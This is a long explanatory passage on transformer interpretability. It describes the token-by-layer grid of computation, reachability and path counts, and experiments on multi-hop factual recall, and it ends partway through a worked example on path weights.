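# Transformers as a grid of tokens and layers: tracing how information flows

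## How a transformer's computation is drawn as a grid

A transformer is a type of neural network and the standard design for large language models, which take in text and compute how likely each possible next word is. To do this, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of the text at each layer. These vectors can be arranged in a grid, with the pieces of text along one axis and the layers along the other. Adding an arrow from one vector to another wherever the first is used to calculate the second turns the grid into a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them.

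Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use this graph to find out which parts of a text affected a prediction and by what route. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) described the inside of a model as a "grid" of this kind in a study of where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. The term has not become standard. Other papers use "information flow graph", "attribution graph" or "computational graph", and they differ on what counts as a point and what counts as an arrow.

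### From a prompt to a prediction

In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the architecture with the example "Fido is a", which a good model should continue with "dog". Almost any noun can follow "a", so the information that makes "dog" likely has to come from "Fido".

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example has three, at positions 1, 2 and 3. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table learned in training. GPT models like those Meng and colleagues studied also add a vector that encodes the token's position.

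The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, and each block adds its output to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After two layers, the vector at position 3 is the embedding of "a" plus two attention outputs and two MLP outputs. The stream may be a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

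Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position 3, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3, and divides each result by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The model then multiplies each value by its weight, adds them up, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position 3. A position therefore reads from the keys and values (K/V for short) at each source position. The key determines how much weight the source gets, and the value is the information read from it.

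A layer runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A causal mask restricts every head so that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position, and without the mask it could get that token directly from the input.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Models also rescale the vector before each block (layer normalisation), but Elhage and colleagues ignore this step for simplicity.

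As an example with invented numbers, let the vectors be two numbers wide, let the layer have one head, and let the stream at position 3 start as (0, 1). Suppose the query at "a" scores 2 against "Fido", 0 against "is" and 1 against "a" itself. The softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides by the total of 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Suppose the three values, after the output matrix, are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Attention then delivers (2.01, 0) from "Fido", (0, 0.09) from "is" and (0, −0.24) from "a". Adding these to the original (0, 1) gives (2.01, 0.85). Suppose the MLP has a single neuron, which subtracts 1 from the first number, keeps the result if it is positive, and adds twice that to the second number. It contributes (0, 2.02), so position 3 leaves layer 1 with the vector (2.01, 2.87).

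Layer 2 repeats the procedure with its own matrices. In layer 1, the key and value at "is" depended only on that token and its position. Layer 1's attention then moved information from position 1 to position 2, so in layer 2 the key and value at "is" can also contain information about Fido.

### The grid defined

Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, with h(i, 0) for the embedding. Layer l then computes two things at each position:

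Attention step: m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Σ a(k, i, j) · h(j, l−1) · W(k), where the sum runs over all heads k and all positions j ≤ i

MLP step: h(i, l) = m(i, l) + MLP(m(i, l))

Here a(k, i, j) is the softmax weight that head k at position i gives to position j, W(k) is the product of that head's value and output matrices, and m is the vector between the two blocks. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same two steps in nearly this form, with layer normalisation left out.

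The grid is a directed graph with one cell for every pair (i, l), where i runs from 1 to the number of tokens and l from 0 to the number of layers. An edge runs from one cell to another when the vector in the first is an input to the layer that produces the vector in the second. In the attention step, each term a · h · W corresponds to an attention edge, which runs from position j to position i one layer up. The bare h(i, l−1) corresponds to a residual edge, which copies the vector up unchanged. Every edge points up a layer, so the graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of edges returns to its starting cell.

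For "Fido is a" and two layers, the grid has 3 × 3 = 9 cells. In each layer, position 1 receives one attention edge, position 2 receives two and position 3 receives three, and each position also receives one residual edge. That makes nine edges per layer and eighteen in total. The MLP is drawn as part of the cell, so it adds no edges.

The halfway vector is the sum of the vectors that arrive along the edges. In the invented example, (2.01, 0.85) is (0, 1) from the residual edge plus the three vectors from the attention edges. When there are several heads, the usual description joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so each head can have its own edge.

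An attention weight, however, can depend on several positions. The 0.67 on "Fido" depends on the query at position 3 and, through the softmax, on the keys at all three positions. The grid needs no extra edges to show this, because all three positions already have an edge into the cell, and it still records exactly which vectors depend on which. But the vector on one edge depends on more than the cell where that edge starts. Reading it as that cell's contribution requires treating the attention weights as constants for the prediction in question, as *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) does explicitly.

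### A fan and a set of wires

Most papers draw the definition directly. Ferrando and Voita place the positions side by side and the layers from bottom to top. They draw lines to each position's halfway vector from the same position and every earlier position in the layer below. The lines fan in from the left, so this can be called a "fan drawing". Meng and colleagues instead draw the layers from left to right and the tokens from top to bottom.

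A wire drawing treats the keys and values as things in their own right. Each position has a vertical wire, the residual stream, and each layer has a horizontal wire, which holds that layer's K/V:

```
layer 2    ●────●────●
           │    │    │
layer 1    ●────●────●
           │    │    │
          Fido  is   a
```

Information moves up and to the right. At each crossing, the model computes a key and a value from the stream and puts them on the horizontal wire. It then reads all the keys and values placed on the wire so far, adds the attention and MLP outputs to the stream, and passes the sum up to the next layer.

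The blog post by nostalgebraist describes this arrangement as a program with a memory instead of wires. The memory has one block per layer, and each block has one slot per position. At each layer, the program writes to its own slot in that layer's block, then reads all the slots up to and including its own. It visits every block once, in order.

In mathematics, a grid graph has its points at whole-number coordinates and joins two points only when they are one unit apart. The wire drawing has this shape. Its crossings for "Fido is a" form a 3-by-2 rectangle with four horizontal and three vertical links between neighbours, and no crossing in a larger model would have more than four neighbours. In the fan drawing, however, no line runs sideways within a layer, and the line from "Fido" to the cell above "a" climbs one row while crossing two columns. With 100 tokens, the last cell in a layer has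 incoming lines from 100 columns.

The convention that keeps the wire drawing tidy can mislead, because a horizontal step is not a step of computation. The key and value from "Fido" pass the crossing at "is" unchanged, and position 3 reads them directly, in the same operation with which it reads its immediate neighbour. A horizontal link also carries more than one vector. By the hundredth token, the wire holds a hundred keys and a hundred values for every head. The fan drawing shows each read as one step, so it is safer for counting anything, including paths between two cells.

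In both drawings, layer 1 at "a" can read only the layer-1 row. This may look odd, because a model generating text handles one token at a time and keeps the K/V of earlier tokens in memory, so the top-layer results for "Fido" already exist when it starts on "a". According to nostalgebraist, the restriction comes from training, where the whole text is available from the start and the hardware can compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. If an early layer could read the late layers of earlier tokens, the model would have to finish "Fido" before it began "is", and it could no longer process the positions in parallel. With the restriction, running token by token gives the same vectors as running layer by layer, so one grid describes both.

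Some recent models are wired differently. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes open-weight models from 2026 that process long texts more efficiently. Among them, Gemma 4 shares K/V between layers and DeepSeek V4 compresses them. If one layer reuses another's K/V, an attention edge may start more than one layer down. The definition still applies, but the edges have to come from the model's own equations rather than the textbook ones.

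### How much detail to include

Papers that agree on the architecture still draw different graphs, partly because some give each layer one node per position and others give it two. Meng and colleagues use one, the state after the whole layer. Ferrando and Voita add a node for the halfway vector m. The MLP is then an edge from m(i, l) to h(i, l), and a second edge between the same nodes represents the residual copy. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026), by Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, lists one vector per token and layer as its nodes, although its equations also use the halfway vector. The group's next paper lists both vectors as nodes. Meng and colleagues mention in a footnote that some GPT variants run attention and the MLP in parallel. Both blocks then take the same input, so there is no halfway vector to draw.

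In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) drew about the coarsest grid possible. They kept one node per token and layer, averaged the attention weights over all heads, mixed in a fixed share for the residual edge, and left out the MLP. Their model had no causal mask, so each node had edges from every position one layer down, including later ones. Leaving out the MLP removes no connections between positions, because the MLP processes each position separately. But it omits much of the computation. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the MLP has significantly more learned parameters than attention.

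Ferrando and Voita score each head's link separately, then add up the scores of all the links that join the same two nodes. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, instead split what a head does between two positions into three edges, one each for the query, the key and the value. This helps distinguish whether a token matters because it attracts attention or because of what it passes on. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, use individual neurons as nodes. Each layer has thousands of neurons, so the complete graph would be unreadable, and their tool displays only the highest-scoring edges at each step.

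*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses a graph with one node per token position and layer and a weight on every edge, but an edge can skip layers if the state it starts from contributes to the state it ends at. A single edge in that graph may therefore stand for many chains of edges in the grid.

The grid is easily confused with the component graph, which goes by similar names but has the parts of the model as its nodes. These are usually the attention heads and MLP blocks, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. They all add to the same residual stream, so the output of any block can affect any later one, and edges join blocks in layers that are far apart. In the grid, the same influence passes along the residual edges one layer at a time. In this literature, a circuit is a subset of the component graph's edges that accounts for some behaviour, and *Can Graph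 Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) treats finding circuits as selecting edges from this graph. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so its component graph has 156 heads and MLP blocks however long the text is.

That compactness comes from merging all the token positions, and Haklay and colleagues measured one drawback of doing so. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small by their estimated effect on a task where the model must supply the right person's name, then ranked them in two ways. One ranking summed the scores over positions, so positive and negative scores could cancel. The other summed absolute values, which cannot cancel. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when the method stayed the same and only the data sample changed. The grid avoids this problem by keeping positions separate, but it is far larger.

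### Counting nodes and edges

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph with two nodes per token and layer, and one attention edge for every combination of head, reading token and source token. For a text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, the graph has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. The paper gives only these totals, but calculating them from the definitions produces exactly the same numbers.

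The grid has one node for each of the 100 token embeddings. Each of the first 31 layers adds two nodes per token, or 200 per layer. The last layer adds only two, because the prediction uses only the last token's final vector. The total is 100 + 31 × 200 + 2 = 6,302 nodes.

For the edges, start with the pairs of tokens that the causal mask allows. Token 1 can read one position, token 2 can read two, and so on up to 100, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pairs. Each of the 32 heads has an edge for each pair, or 161,600 attention edges in a layer. Every token also has a residual edge around the attention block, a residual edge around the MLP, and an edge for the MLP itself, which adds 300. In the last layer only the last token counts, with 32 × 100 attention edges and 3 others. The sum is

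31 × (32 × 5,050 + 300) + 3,203 = 5,022,103.

The paper's formula allows 32 × 100 + 1 incoming edges at every token's attention step, but masking sets some of them to zero, according to a footnote. The total excludes these masked edges and would be 9,932,503 with them.

Attention accounts for 5,012,800 of the edges, or 99.8%, while the residual and MLP edges together account for only 9,303. These counts are a poor measure of how much each part contributes to the computation, because an MLP with thousands of neurons counts as one edge, and so does an attention weight of practically zero. Attention edges also increase faster than the others as the text gets longer, because their number grows with the square of its length. At 200 tokens, the nodes roughly double, to 12,602, while the edges roughly quadruple, to 19,964,203.

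Coarser choices make the graph much smaller. The table shows three of them for the same 100 tokens, 32 layers and 32 heads, with the causal mask applied and only the last token counted in the last layer.

| Version of the grid | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes per layer, separate heads (Kervadec and colleagues) | 6,302 | 5,022,103 |
| Two nodes per layer, heads merged, residual edge merged with the token's attention to itself (Ferrando and Voita) | 6,302 | 162,852 |
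| One node per layer, heads averaged, no MLP (Abnar and Zuidema, with a mask added) | 3,201 | 156,650 |

Merging the heads accounts for nearly all of the reduction. A percentage of "the graph" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which graph is meant. Kervadec and colleagues find that about 0.1% of the edges is enough to recover a model's most likely next token. For a text of this length, that would be about 5,000 edges, but 5,000 edges would be 3% of the graph with merged heads.

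## Which cells can influence which

One cell of the grid can influence another only if a chain of edges leads from the first to the second. Without such a chain, changing the vector in the first cell does not change the vector in the second. When a chain exists, the second cell is reachable from the first. Reachability depends only on the mask, the residual edges and the number of layers, so neither training nor the input text changes it.

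With the ordinary causal mask, every edge goes up one layer, to the same position or a later one. The cell at position j after layer m can therefore reach a different cell at position i after layer l exactly when j ≤ i and m < l. With one cell per token and layer, a 32-layer model processing 100 tokens has 3,300 cells, including the embeddings. In this grid, 50 × 16 = 800 cells in lower layers can reach the cell at position 50 after layer 16, and that cell can reach 51 × 16 = 816 cells in higher layers. The other 1,683 cells, just over half the grid, have no connection to it in either direction.

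### Multiplying out the layers

Other masks need a calculation. Let A be a table with one row and one column per position. The entry A[i, j] is 1 if the mask lets position i read position j within a single layer, or if i = j, because of the residual edge. Otherwise it is 0. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) builds the same table but swaps the order of the indices partway through. In this report, the row is always the reader and the column is always the source, as in the attention weights a(k, i, j).

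After two layers, position i can depend on the token at position j if some position k links them: i reads k in layer 2, and k has read j in layer 1. In symbols,

(A²)[i, j] = OR over all k of (A[i, k] AND A[k, j]).

This is matrix multiplication with AND in place of "times" and OR in place of "plus", so every entry stays 0 or 1. Repeating the step gives the L-th Boolean power of A, which has a 1 exactly where the embedding at position j can reach position i's cell after layer L. If the layers have different masks, the product of their matrices replaces the power.

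Suppose there are four tokens and each position can read only itself and its left-hand neighbour:

```
     A            A²           A³
  1 0 0 0      1 0 0 0      1 0 0 0
  1 1 0 0      1 1 0 0      1 1 0 0
  0 1 1 0      1 1 1 0      1 1 1 0
  0 0 1 1      0 1 1 1      1 1 1 1
```

The bottom-left entry turns to 1 only in A³, so nothing about the first token can reach the fourth position before layer 3.

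This is a sliding window of two tokens, a small case of a mask that saves computation on long texts. A window of w tokens includes the position itself, so one layer reaches back at most w − 1 positions. Each edge in a chain through L layers goes back between 0 and w − 1 positions, so the chain can cover any distance from 0 to L(w − 1). With a window of 4,096 tokens and 32 layers, the last position can depend on tokens up to 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 positions back. In a text of 200,000 tokens, information from the first token would need 49 layers to reach the last position. A single layer with the full causal mask, anywhere in the stack, removes the limit, because residual edges carry information through all the other layers.

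When every layer has the full causal mask, A has ones on and below the diagonal, and A² equals A. Every position has access to every earlier token after one layer. More layers add no new pairs and only let a position read its sources in a more processed form. A two-way mask, as in the model Abnar and Zuidema studied, makes A all ones, so every token can reach every position after one layer. Edges still go only from lower layers to higher ones, so no cell can influence another in its own layer or below.

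### Where reachability settles

Li and Guo prove that, for any mask, the powers of A stop changing once there are enough layers. Their proof uses the residual edges, which put ones on the diagonal of A. If a pair has a chain after L layers, it still has one after L + 1, because a residual edge can extend the old chain. The number of ones therefore never falls. It also cannot exceed the number of entries, so at some layer it stays the same, and from then on multiplying by A changes nothing. Without residual edges, the powers can keep changing forever. If two positions could read only each other, each would depend on the other's token after an odd number of layers and on its own after an even number.

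Let R be the matrix at which the powers settle, and write j ⪯ i when R[i, j] = 1, meaning that j reaches i. Every position reaches itself, and if j reaches k and k reaches i, then j reaches i. Li and Guo merge any positions that reach each other into one node, so information flows in at most one direction between two nodes. This makes the relation between nodes a partial order. A Hasse diagram shows this order, leaving out every arrow that a chain of shorter arrows can replace.

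The diagram for a causal mask is a single chain from the first token to the last, while the diagram for a two-way mask is a single node. A mask that is two-way within blocks of tokens and causal between blocks gives a chain of blocks. Li and Guo design a mask in which information flows from both ends of the text to a chosen position. Its diagram is a V, and the order is only partial because tokens on opposite sides of that position cannot reach each other.

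A sliding window produces the same chain as the full causal mask only if the model has enough layers. The 32-layer model above has too few for 200,000 tokens, so the relevant matrix for that text is A³², not R. The order also relates positions rather than cells, so it doesn't show the layer at which information arrives.

### Early results early, late results late

Each layer can read only what the layer below has produced, at its own position and earlier ones. The blog post *information flow in transformers* describes the resulting trade-off. Keys and values 80% of the way up the stack can reflect a lot of computation, but a later token can read them only when its own pass is 80% complete, which leaves few layers to build on them. Keys and values 20% of the way up have had little processing, but they leave later tokens plenty of layers to build on them.

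In the example with 100 tokens, 833 of the cells with no connection to the cell at position 50 after layer 16 are at earlier positions, at layer 16 or higher. A model that generates the text one token at a time has already computed all 833 when it starts on position 50, but none of them can affect that cell.

Training on all positions in parallel requires this restriction. A computer can fill in the grid in any order as long as it computes each cell after all the cells with edges into it, so going row by row in training gives the same vectors as going column by column in generation. For 100 tokens and 32 layers, going row by row takes 32 rounds, each computing 100 cells in parallel.

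The column order relies on the causal mask. No cell at "Fido" depends on "is", so the keys and values in memory stay correct when "is" arrives. With a two-way mask, each new token would change the columns before it, and the model would have to recompute them.

Computing the grid row by row works only because no edges run downward. If the top cell at each token fed into the first layer of the next token, 32 rounds would become 3,200. Recurrent networks, the older design for text, have this problem. The blog post compares training a recurrent network to running a loop inside a loop, whereas a transformer needs only a single loop.

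### The way back down

Every edge leads to a higher layer, so the layer-1 cell at any position depends only on the embeddings of the tokens up to that position. A result from the top of an earlier column can affect that cell only by changing which tokens appear there. During generation, the model turns the top vector of the latest column into probabilities, a sampling procedure picks a token, and that token's embedding becomes the bottom cell of the next column. During training, this link is missing because the next token comes from the training text.

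The link also carries little information. A choice among 50,000 vocabulary entries conveys at most 15.6 bits, whereas the vector behind it may hold thousands of numbers. Anything else the last layer computed is lost, since no layer above uses it. But the model can pass on more information by generating more tokens. Once it has written out an intermediate result, all its layers can use that result in later steps, which is one reason why prompting for step-by-step reasoning ("chain of thought") can help. Some experimental designs add other routes, for instance by looping the layers or letting lower layers use the outputs of higher ones.

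### Questions that take two steps

If a model does not write down an intermediate result, it has to compute that result in a low enough layer for the layers above to carry out the next step. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested whether this constraint explains failures on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step leads from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If the model identifies Lennon only in a high layer, and the layers above cannot retrieve his spouse's name, the model may fail even though its lower layers could have retrieved it.

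The team built 82,020 such queries from Wikidata. For each of six models, they removed queries that the model could answer by a shortcut, such as giving "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is". They then collected the remaining queries where the model answered each step correctly when asked separately but got the combined question wrong.

To see where the bridge entity emerged, they copied vectors into a second prompt that leads the model to describe the entity a vector encodes. At the last token of the first step ("Imagine"), they could decode the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. In four of the six models, it appeared in later layers, on average, when the model failed. The largest shift was in LLaMA 3 8B, from layer 8.9 to 11.9. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

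They then added the missing downward edge by hand. In this procedure, called back-patching, they recorded the vector at one position in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. They did this at "Imagine" and, separately, at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Failures tested | Repaired at end of first step | Repaired at last token |
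|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages rest on a lenient criterion. A failure counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. Biran and colleagues also report no control in which they inserted an unrelated vector, so some repairs may come from disturbing the computation rather than from giving it more layers.

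Later tests with controls found smaller effects. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) back-patched the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 on questions that shift a weekday twice. The control inserted a vector from another question with a different answer. After trying 78 layer pairs, Serval retested the best two. In one run, moving the vector from layer 19 to layer 10 gave 40.0% correct answers, against 31.2% for the control, while moving it from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 38.8%, against 36.0%. The order reversed in the next run, on 420 fresh questions, where the 16-to-13 patch beat its control by 8.6 percentage points and the 19-to-10 patch scored 1.0 point below its control. Although weekday arithmetic differs from factual recall, the result is a reason to distrust a success rate that takes the best of hundreds of layer pairs.

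*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) studied how models answer questions about images that require recognising the pictured object and then recalling a fact about it. For each of three LLaVA-family models, it selected questions that the model got wrong but its underlying text-only model got right. Back-patching over a fixed range of layers corrected 13% of these errors. Copying in the text-only model's early MLP outputs corrected 35% at well-chosen positions and 16% at random ones.

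The same study nevertheless supports the idea that the first step can finish too late. In the LLaVA models, simple classifiers could identify the object from the vectors only from the middle layers on. In two models that recalled facts about as well from images as from text, they could do so from the early layers. Most of the models also did better when they wrote out their reasoning. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, close to its text-only counterpart's 72%, although LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%.

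Inserting the same information at different layers gives more direct evidence. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, replaced the vector at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the model's own vector for the right country. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this worked in layers 2 to 10. Across the models tested, early insertion raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% achieved by naming the country. Insertion in late layers failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports a matching pattern for facts that researchers write into a single layer. Early layers work best when the question needs the fact for its first step, and late layers work best when it needs the fact for its second.

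Timing is only part of the explanation. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about family relations. The model answered 52.3% correctly and gave the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the failures, late layers strengthened the right answer but strengthened the bridge entity more. Training matters too. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts. The model learned to combine two facts only if the second had served as a second step in training. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, because the upper layers had learned to output a finished answer rather than look one up. Even in ordinary pretraining, the ability comes late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion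 training tokens, reached about 50% on a very simple two-step question.

Longer questions may not follow the step-by-step order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded entities from Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared first, as expected. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question, at layer 5.6. A cell at layer 4 can read nothing above layer 3, so in any single question where the answer appears first, that early answer cannot have come from the later bridge vector. The model either found the answer another way or used the bridge entity before the decoding method could detect it.

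### Possible paths and used paths

Reachability is most useful for ruling out routes in this way. It reveals much less about which of the remaining routes a model uses. An attention edge is a 1 in A even if its weight is practically zero. Under the full causal mask, "Fido" and "is" can both reach the last position after one layer, so the matrix gives no reason to prefer either as the source of "dog".

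A path can also be expensive to use. In *InfoFlow* (2026), Yu, Bao and colleagues track which input positions remain recoverable at each token and layer, and how many parameters it takes to recover them. They prove that an attention head can cheaply retrieve by content only the token with the highest score. For the token with the k-th highest score, where k is 2 or more, the number of parameters needed is at least of the order of

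ε^(1 − (T − k − 1)/(n + 1)),

where T is the length of the text, n the width of the head and ε the permitted error. For a head 128 numbers wide, an error of 0.1 and the second-highest token, the bound has no force below about 130 tokens, but at 1,293 tokens it is of the order of a billion parameters. If a model with one head per layer relies on the cheap kind of retrieval alone, a position can hold information about at most two tokens after one layer and four after two. The reachability matrix for the same model, which has no causal mask, is all ones after the first layer.

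Information can even reach the last token without determining the output. Biran and colleagues collected cases where models answered incorrectly, and in 33% to 65% of them, depending on the model, they could decode the correct final answer at the last token.

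## How many paths join two cells, and what the number shows

Multiplying the matrix A by itself with ordinary arithmetic, in place of AND and OR, shows how many paths join two cells and not only whether one exists. For "Fido is a" under the full causal mask, two layers give:

```
    A          A × A
  1 0 0        1 0 0
  1 1 0        2 1 0
  1 1 1        3 2 1
```

The 3 at the bottom left is the number of paths from the embedding of "Fido" to the cell at "a" after layer 2. One path stays at "Fido" in layer 1 and moves to "a" in layer 2. Another moves to "is" in layer 1 and to "a" in layer 2. The last moves to "a" in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2.

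### Deriving the count

Under the causal mask, a path through k layers is any list of positions p₀, p₁, …, pₖ that never decreases. The number of paths between two cells is the number of such lists that start at the first cell's position and end at the second's.

Let the end lie m positions to the right of the start. A path then spreads m single steps over k layers, and some layers may get none. Write a star for each step and a bar for each boundary between layers. With m = 2 and k = 2, the possible arrangements are |★★, ★|★ and ★★|, which are the three paths above in the same order. In general there are m stars and k − 1 bars. Choosing which of the m + k − 1 places hold stars fixes the path, so the number of paths is

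C(m + k − 1, m) = (m + k − 1)! / (m! (k − 1)!).

For two cells 100 positions and 32 layers apart, this is C(131, 100), or about 1.1 × 10³⁰.

In a 2025 post on information flow in transformers, the pseudonymous writer janus gives the number of paths as C(m + n, n), where a path goes m positions to the right and n layers up. The two formulas agree when n = k − 1. The post counts paths along the wires, from the K/V of one layer to the point where attention reads the K/V n layers higher. Such a path uses n + 1 horizontal wires, including the first and the last. Each run along a wire is a single attention read, whatever its length, so a path with n upward moves has n + 1 reads. It is easy to enter n = 32 by mistake for a stack of 32 layers, which gives 4.6 × 10³⁰, about four times too many.

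janus remarks that the number soon exceeds the number of atoms in the visible universe. With 32 layers, it passes 10⁸⁰, a common estimate for the atoms, at a distance of about 4,700 tokens.

The formula so far counts all the links between two cells as one edge. A model with H heads per layer has H attention edges in place of that one, and a path that stays at its position can also take the residual edge. Suppose a path uses attention in s of the k layers and the residual edge in the rest. There are C(k, s) ways to choose the attention layers, Hˢ ways to choose the heads, and C(m + s − 1, m) ways to divide the m steps among those layers. The total is the product of these three numbers, summed over s from 1 to k. In each layer the path can also go through the MLP or around it, which multiplies the total by 2ᵏ.

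| What counts as a separate path | 2 positions, 2 layers, 1 head | 100 positions, 32 layers, 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Different positions only | 3 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Different heads and residual edges too | 5 | 2.0 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Going through or around each MLP too | 20 | 8.8 × 10⁸⁷ |

The model computes the same thing in all three rows. The last number is more than 10⁵⁷ times the first only because the drawing is more detailed.

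### Residual networks as collections of paths

Researchers counted paths in image-recognition networks before they did in language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose blocks add their output to their input, as transformer layers do. A path can go through or skip each block, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths.

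Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks to classify small images, then deleted blocks without retraining. Deleting one block removes half the paths, yet the error hardly changed, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. In VGG, an older design with no skip connections and so only one path, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. With ten blocks deleted, the residual network kept 2⁴⁴ of its 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand (the paper gives one in a million), and its error was still only about 0.2. The researchers concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models that combine their outputs and still work well when a few are removed.

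Their measurements also show that the number of paths is a poor measure of their importance. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. They multiplied the gradient per path by the number of paths of each length and found that most of the gradient came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, or roughly 5 to 17 blocks, and almost none came from the most common paths.

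Later work supported the emphasis on short paths. *Multi-Residual Networks*, a 2016 follow-up, replaced depth with parallel branches. A 14-layer network with ten branches per block had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.37% for the better of two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. *On residual network depth* (2025) returns to the ensemble view and connects it to the finding that a wide, shallow residual network can outperform a thin, very deep one.

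The word "ensemble" suggests more independence than the equations allow. For two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

There are four paths but only three terms, because f₂ takes the sum of two paths as its input. Since f₂ is non-linear, its output does not split into one part for each path. With 54 blocks, there are 2⁵⁴ paths and 55 terms.

### From many paths to introspection

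janus uses the path count in an argument about introspection, here meaning a model's ability to report on its own earlier processing. The argument starts from the keys and values, which keep earlier internal states available to later positions. Those states then arrive by an astronomical number of paths, each with its own sequence of transformations, and janus suspects that the redundancy helps the model reconstruct them. It follows, according to janus, that the architecture permits introspection and that people who call it impossible in principle are wrong. How models use this freedom in practice is a separate question, as janus grants.

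The premise about keys and values is right, but they contain only information from the vector in the cell below, and they may contain less than it does. In Llama 3 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, but the values that later positions can read from a layer have only 1,024. Later positions also cannot read the last layer's results, apart from the chosen token.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how far a trace of an earlier state travels. They gave a network nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the residual stream at every word of one sentence. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the vector at a later token. Even in networks with random weights, the classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. These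 figures come from very strong injections, eight times the length of a typical vector. When the team blocked all attention from the altered sentence to later tokens, the trace disappeared completely. An earlier state can therefore leave a detectable trace in later cells even when the network is untrained.

### Why the paths are not separate channels

The premise about the number of paths is arithmetically correct, but it supports much less than it seems to, because all 10³⁰ paths in the example are made from the same 3,131 cells between the start and the end, and every position in a layer uses the same weight matrices.

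In the attention part of the model, this makes most paths duplicates. Take one head per layer, leave out the MLPs, and treat the attention weights as constants. Suppose that in layer 1, "is" gives "Fido" a weight of 0.5 and "a" gives it 0.67, while "Fido" can read only itself and so has a weight of 1. In layer 2, let "a" give weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to "Fido", "is" and itself. The three paths then have these weights:

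- through "Fido": 1 × 0.2 = 0.2
- through "is": 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- through "a": 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.335

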